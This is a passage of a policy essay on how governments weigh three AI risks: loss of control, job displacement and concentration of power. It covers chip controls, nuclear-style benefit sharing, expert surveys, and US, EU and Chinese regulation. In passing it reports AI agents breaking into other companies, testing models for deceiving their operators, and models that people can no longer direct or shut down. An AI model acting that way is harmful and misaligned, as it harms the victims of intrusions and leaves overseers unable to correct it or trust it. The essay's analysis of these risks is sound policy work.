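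The Philippines could tax AI services that its own people buy, but the United States might object. In June 2025 Canada dropped a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A poorer country would have less power to resist such pressure. The tax also wouldn't apply to the bank in the example, which buys its AI in America.

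Chip controls add to the inequality. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that someone will send them on to China. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if exporters file certain reports. An American cloud company can put chips in a Malaysian data centre without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one. The exemption makes sense if American companies are less likely to pass chips on, but it also steers the profits from local data centres towards American owners.

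Amodei is cautious about data centres abroad for a different reason. The government of a country with weak legal safeguards could seize a very large one and use the AI running in it. He considers this a smaller danger than China's own AI industry, and accepts that data centres abroad may help democracies compete. But many poorer countries have weak legal safeguards, so a strict version of his policy would keep large data centres out of places that badly want the investment.

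The controls could also backfire by pushing customers toward Chinese AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the United States still wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate purposes. But a hospital in Indonesia that can't get affordable American AI may download a Chinese open-weight model instead.

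### The nuclear bargain

Some proposals would reduce both the rivalry and the inequality by copying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they don't divert nuclear material into bombs. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that have this technology promise to help them get it. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons for now, but promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

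Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many members complain that the five nuclear powers it recognizes have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament.

According to *New DeepMind report on institutions for global AI governance*, many discussions of AI governance use the IAEA and the international bodies for civil aviation and particle physics as models. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) comes closest to the nuclear bargain. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Under O'Keefe's plan, member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and work together to stop countries outside the group from undercutting them.

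Under the American chip rule, the Commerce Department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, but it offers them nothing for helping to enforce the rule. Benefit sharing could complete the bargain by adding a reward. For example, Malaysia might let inspectors check where the chips in its data centres are in exchange for a guaranteed supply for its own companies.

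*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three things a country could receive. They would affect jobs, incomes and control quite differently.

| What a country receives | Possible gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power or data | Local companies can build and run their own AI | The same chips could train a dangerous model |
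| Access to AI systems | Better services, for example in clinics and schools | Local employers may replace workers, and the supplier can cut off access |
| Part of the proceeds | Money to support displaced workers | Foreign companies or taxpayers have to keep paying |

Sharing money carries the least security risk, but the amounts might be modest. Amodei imagines AI and related companies taking in about $3 trillion a year. A 1% share would be $30 billion, about a seventh of what rich countries gave in official development aid in 2024. The Centre's paper suggests that interested governments could start low-risk forms of sharing now. It also notes that some powerful governments may support sharing because it serves their own economic and security interests. That could make them more willing to pay, but also to withdraw the benefits from a country that displeased them.

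### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Nuclear inspectors track material that is scarce and hard to make. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. An AI model is harder to track, because one with a trillion parameters might take up one or two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive, and copying it leaves the original in place. Inspectors could count chips instead, since only a few companies can make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But they would have to keep lowering the chip limit as training methods improved.

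Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A power reactor usually runs on uranium that isn't enriched enough for a bomb, and turning it into weapons material takes further steps that inspectors can look for. By contrast, an AI model that can repair software can often attack it too. Even nuclear sharing has gone wrong, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

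Companies own most frontier AI, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons covered by the treaty. An American president who promised Kenya access to the best models would have to buy that access from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, or get a law passed forcing them to provide it. Google DeepMind's institute has published *The case for global benefit from AI*, but the essay doesn't oblige Google's shareholders to give anything away.

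Many poor countries would also have little to bargain with. Sweden and Switzerland had worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, so their promise to stop was worth something to the nuclear powers. A country with no advanced chips and no prospect of training a frontier model gives up nothing by promising not to train one. It has as little leverage as a worker whose job an AI system can do for $5,000. A few countries have more to offer, such as the Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking machines, or Malaysia, which hosts data centres. The others would depend largely on the generosity of richer countries, or on those countries' fear of what happens if hundreds of millions of people lose work and get nothing in return.

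## How governments, experts and the public weigh the three risks

Legislators, officials and journalists have limited time, and some critics think warnings about human extinction use up too much of it. In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. The UK's House of Lords similarly thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it could not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. If the critics are right, work on loss of control takes time away from jobs and inequality even when the policies don't conflict.

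### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. All three took place in 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so the groups read about different subjects in the same tone.

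The headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. Job losses, bias and misinformation were among the harms that worried people most.

One result, from the second experiment, supported the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and it did not appear again in the third and largest experiment. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms.

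The experiments are much weaker evidence about legislatures. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about her job, but a committee that spends 12 of its 20 days of AI hearings on runaway systems has only eight left for everything else, however concerned its members are about unemployment. Reading five headlines is also very different from being lobbied for two years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open how warnings about extinction affect funding and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers could count hearings, grants and staff before and after a surge of interest in extinction.

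Official documents give a rough idea of which risks have received attention. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026, including bills that never passed. A language model classified which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it described measures against them in detail.

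| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Racing between developers or states | 251 | 41 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 21 | 1 |

AI that pursues its own goals and AI that makes jobs worse each appear in only about one document in twenty, so it is hard to argue that one has crowded out the other. The critics could point to dangerous capabilities, which get over three times as much coverage, but that category includes hacking and weapons design as well as AI that might escape control.

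The count leaves out laws that don't mention AI, such as those on unemployment insurance and monopolies, so it understates what the government does about jobs and power. It also gives a minor bill the same weight as an executive order. Because it treats the whole period as a single block, it can't show whether attention moved from one risk to another.

Large companies rarely mention the same risks in public. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for acknowledgements of AI risks. Forty-one companies mentioned discrimination, three mentioned inequality and unemployment, and two mentioned misaligned AI. None mentioned concentration of power. The sample left out several leading AI developers because they weren't publicly listed, and companies may be working on risks they don't discuss in public.

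### How specialists rank the risks

The most detailed comparison of the risks comes from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's, with reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) recruited 272 specialists in 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI's risks, and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

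Without new measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 18% for concentration of power and about 17% for misaligned AI. With practical measures, the figures fell to 12%, 11% and 9%. They also put inequality and unemployment at 11% with practical measures, about the same as the risks related to control. The differences are too small to support a ranking. For concentration of power without new measures, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 25%.

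The similar percentages may also describe very different events. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. One of the experts complained that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would reach the financial threshold, even in a future that was otherwise going well. Jones values a life at $10 million, which would make a million deaths a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm might not be equivalent. Deciding whether to spend the next dollar on retraining or on alignment would require a scale that distinguishes between these cases.

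The study's categories also do not match the distinctions that matter for policy. The study groups unemployment with inequality and includes an unfair distribution of benefits in concentration of power. Redistribution might therefore improve the score for concentration of power without changing who controls the technology.

Experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is, especially for misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which have no past cases. Some doubted that AI has goals of its own. Others thought practical measures would do little, because nobody has a general theory of how such goals emerge.

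The experts also disagreed about who should act on job loss. The panel gave most of the responsibility for AI's risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. But one member argued that a company selling automation owes nothing to the workers it displaces, just as makers of solar panels aren't responsible for coal miners' jobs, and that employers, unions and governments should look after those workers. More data on which workers are exposed wouldn't settle this disagreement.

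People who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than average, and these experts mostly scored the risks they specialise in. In a separate question, all of them could choose up to three worries from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24% and dangerous capabilities with 22%. The last round took place eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Those break-ins might have changed some answers about control had they happened earlier.

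### Economists and the public

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement issued on 13 July 2026 and organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). It says AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It mentions large-scale job displacement as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity, and calls for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

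The July statement does not mention losing control of AI. A well-known statement from May 2023, which Hoes and Gilardi quote, compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention jobs. Yoshua Bengio signed both. Commenting on the July statement, he called for "collective, democratic choices" instead of letting market forces leave most citizens behind, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

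The economists' statement soon had nearly 2,000 signatures, from people as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes this broad support to the statement being short and vague. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers were being told to act before they knew what they were doing, and said he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu, who signed, replied that the pursuit of AGI is already an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, so AI needs to change direction.

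Signatories didn't have to predict job losses. A month earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Half expected no net effect, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). An economist who expects no net loss can still sign, because workers may need a great deal of help moving between jobs even if the total number of jobs stays the same.

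The public is more pessimistic about jobs than AI experts are. In Pew Research Center surveys published in April 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

Many Americans also want caution about losing control of AI. In an October 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. In a Gallup poll earlier that year, four-fifths of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

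These polls can't show which risk people would put first, because they asked different questions and let people say they were concerned about every risk. A more useful poll would give people a fixed sum to divide between safety testing and support for displaced workers. People's answers would also depend on how capable they expect AI to become. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Someone who doesn't expect such systems has little reason to fear losing control of them, but might still expect today's chatbots to replace call-centre workers.

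### The United States

An earlier American policy covered the three risks together. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed by President Joe Biden, warned in one sentence that AI could "displace and disempower workers", stifle competition and threaten national security. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and assigned work on jobs to the Labor Department and the government's economists. It also set up a White House AI Council that included the secretaries of labor, commerce and defense. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

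President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is mainly about computer security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as a plan to better defend government systems and protect critical infrastructure. Developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the framework for this early access and directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

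The order doesn't require a licence or approval for new models. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. An early look at a model could reveal that it is good at hacking, but it wouldn't prevent an incident during testing, such as the one at OpenAI in July.

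The administration set out its policy on jobs in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which it told the Labor Department to create a research hub on AI and the labour market. In the same plan, it called for research into controlling AI systems but gave that work to other agencies.

The bill in Congress that comes closest to combining the risks is the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of advanced AI would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before deployment. The department would also collect data on how likely "adverse AI incidents" are. According to FedScoop, these include loss of control, scheming by AI systems, and serious damage to civil liberties and economic competition. The definition, also quoted in Reason (2025), covers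 the erosion of healthy labour markets as well.

Such testing would be difficult to apply to jobs, though. Testers can check whether a model deceives its operators by giving it opportunities to do so, but they can't tell from the model alone how many people it will put out of work, because that depends on its price, on employers and on the other models on sale. The Energy Department, whose laboratories work on nuclear weapons and supercomputers, also has little experience of labour markets. A separate bill from Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2025).

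According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the testing programme would start within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent framework within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A report presenting evidence on labour markets and loss of control side by side could help legislators even if the department couldn't say how to trade one off against the other. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still a proposal in February 2026.

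Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October after the company had circulated it in Congress, is about safety, as is the Sanders-Casar bill. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that provision. Depending on how its wording was read, the provision could have affected jobs as well as safety, because states have passed most of the American laws that limit where employers may use AI.

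### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with employment and loss of control in separate parts. It classifies AI as high-risk if employers use it to choose applicants, promote or dismiss staff, assign tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor performance. Developers must manage the risks of these systems, test their accuracy and design them so that a person can oversee them. Employers must tell workers before using one. The act also bans most systems meant to read employees' emotions.

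These rules protect people from unfair treatment by AI at work, but not from being replaced by it. A bank has to comply with them if it uses AI to decide which clerks to dismiss, but it may not have to if it replaces all its clerks with AI, because software that processes payments isn't making decisions about employees.

Under a separate directive on platform work, only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a delivery rider or driver. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

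Loss of control comes under the act's rules for general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders-Casar bill. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to do this. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

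The code also tells companies to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to economic security and dangers from concentration of power. A company could therefore decide that its model might cause mass unemployment and treat that as a systemic risk. But the company makes the first judgement itself, and has an obvious interest in deciding otherwise. Signing the code is voluntary, though the duties in the act also apply to companies that don't sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

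The 2026 amendment to the act widened the gap between the two parts by delaying the rules for high-risk uses. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the date is now December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. For now, the EU can fine a developer that ignores the danger of losing control, but most of the act's protections for job applicants and employees have yet to take effect.

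### China

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, lists disruption of employment among AI's effects on society and warns that AI could escape human control. One of its principles is that people should be able to trust AI applications and prevent them from getting out of control. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. China's binding rules on generative AI mostly concern what content it may produce for the public, how companies label its output and which services they must register.

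China's government wants both rapid AI adoption and protection for workers. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in August 2025, aims for use of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Under the plan, officials are also to assess the risks that AI applications pose to employment and direct innovation towards fields that could create many jobs, much as Acemoglu recommends.

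Labour law can also slow the replacement of workers by AI. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker just because it had replaced his job with AI. If other arbitrators and courts follow this ruling, an employer will have to offer retraining or another post first, or negotiate a settlement. The ruling doesn't protect job seekers when companies use AI instead of hiring.

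In July 2026, China for the first time set no numerical target for how many urban jobs it would create over the next five years, beSpacific reported. Officials may be unsure how AI will affect employment, but a target for new jobs is also less useful because China's working-age population is shrinking. Without a target, local officials have one less reason to discourage employers from automating.

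### Who is responsible for what

In all three places, different bodies deal with different risks.

| | Loss of control | Jobs and incomes | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the security agencies | The Labor Department, and the Treasury for taxes | The Justice Department and the FTC |
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office | Mostly national governments | The Commission's competition department |
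| China | The Cyberspace Administration | The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security | The State Administration for Market Regulation |

The table is simplified, especially on concentration of power. Competition authorities can stop a merger, but they have no authority over a president who uses AI against his opponents. Courts, legislatures and armed forces have to guard against such abuse, and in China the Communist Party controls all three.

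None of these bodies has to weigh the three risks against one another. A president, the European Commission and China's State Council each oversee several of the relevant departments and could ask them to do so, but the measures described above don't require this. The closest thing to a requirement is in the Commission's own guidelines, under which its staff should assess the economic, social and environmental effects of major proposals, but the Commission proposed the 2026 amendment without a full assessment of this kind.

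Separate bodies can still produce a sensible set of policies, since each can use its own instrument on its own target. Problems arise when one body's measure affects another's target. If the AI Office delayed a model for safety reasons, employers might put off automating and tax revenue might fall, but no employment or finance ministry would have had to comment first. A modest remedy would be to require each agency to publish an estimate of how its main decisions affect the other two risks. This would slow decisions, so an agency that must act within days of an incident would need an exemption.

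### How the method affects the choice

A body responsible for all three risks would still need a way to compare policies. It could use cost-benefit analysis, which means converting each policy's effects into money, multiplying them by their probabilities and choosing the policy with the highest total. It could follow a precautionary rule and choose the policy whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. Or it could use least-regret choice, as Google DeepMind's researchers did, and choose the policy that can never turn out much worse than the best alternative.

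In the invented example below, fast development has a 10% chance of leading to a serious loss of control. The figures measure how much better or worse off society is than today.

| Policy | If AI stays under control | If the danger is real | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth with transfers | 100 | −200 | **70** | −200 | 200 |
| Tests before release, with wage insurance | 70 | −60 | 57 | −60 | **60** |
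| Long pause | 10 | 0 | 9 | **0** | 90 |

Under cost-benefit analysis, the best choice is fast growth; under precaution, it is the pause; and under least regret, it is the tests. People can agree on the facts and still disagree about how much a 10% chance of disaster should count, and a government settles much of that question when it picks a method.

The choice of policy also depends on how likely the danger is. With the same figures, cost-benefit analysis favours the tests over fast growth only when the probability is above about 18%. Two departments that estimated it at 15% and 20% would therefore recommend different policies, and the experts in the Delphi study disagreed by far more than that.

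Scoring policies on several criteria lets officials compare them without converting every effect into money. Suppose officials score the policies out of ten on jobs, incomes and control. Fast growth gets 3, 9 and 2, the tests get 5, 7 and 6, and the pause gets 6, 2 and 9. With equal weights, the tests score highest with 18 points, one more than the pause. If control counts double, the pause comes first by 26 to 24. The scores make it easy to see where each policy does badly, but the result depends on the chosen weights. Officials who already prefer one policy can often find weights that favour it, so they should settle the weights before they see the scores.

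Each method suits some of the risks better than others. Cost-benefit analysis suits job displacement because economists can estimate lost wages fairly well. It works poorly for loss of control, where the result can depend on one disputed probability, and for concentration of power, which has no price. It also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. A policy that earns owners $100 billion and costs displaced workers $60 billion shows a net gain of $40 billion. If the workers' losses count double because they are poorer, the same policy shows a net loss of $20 billion. Guidance issued by the Biden administration in 2023 let agencies use weights like these, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

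A precautionary approach suits irreversible harm, so it tends to put preventing loss of control ahead of protecting jobs. It gives no clear answer when every option could end in disaster. A government could cite caution as a reason to pause AI development if it most fears losing control of AI, or to speed it up if it most fears that China will develop advanced AI first.
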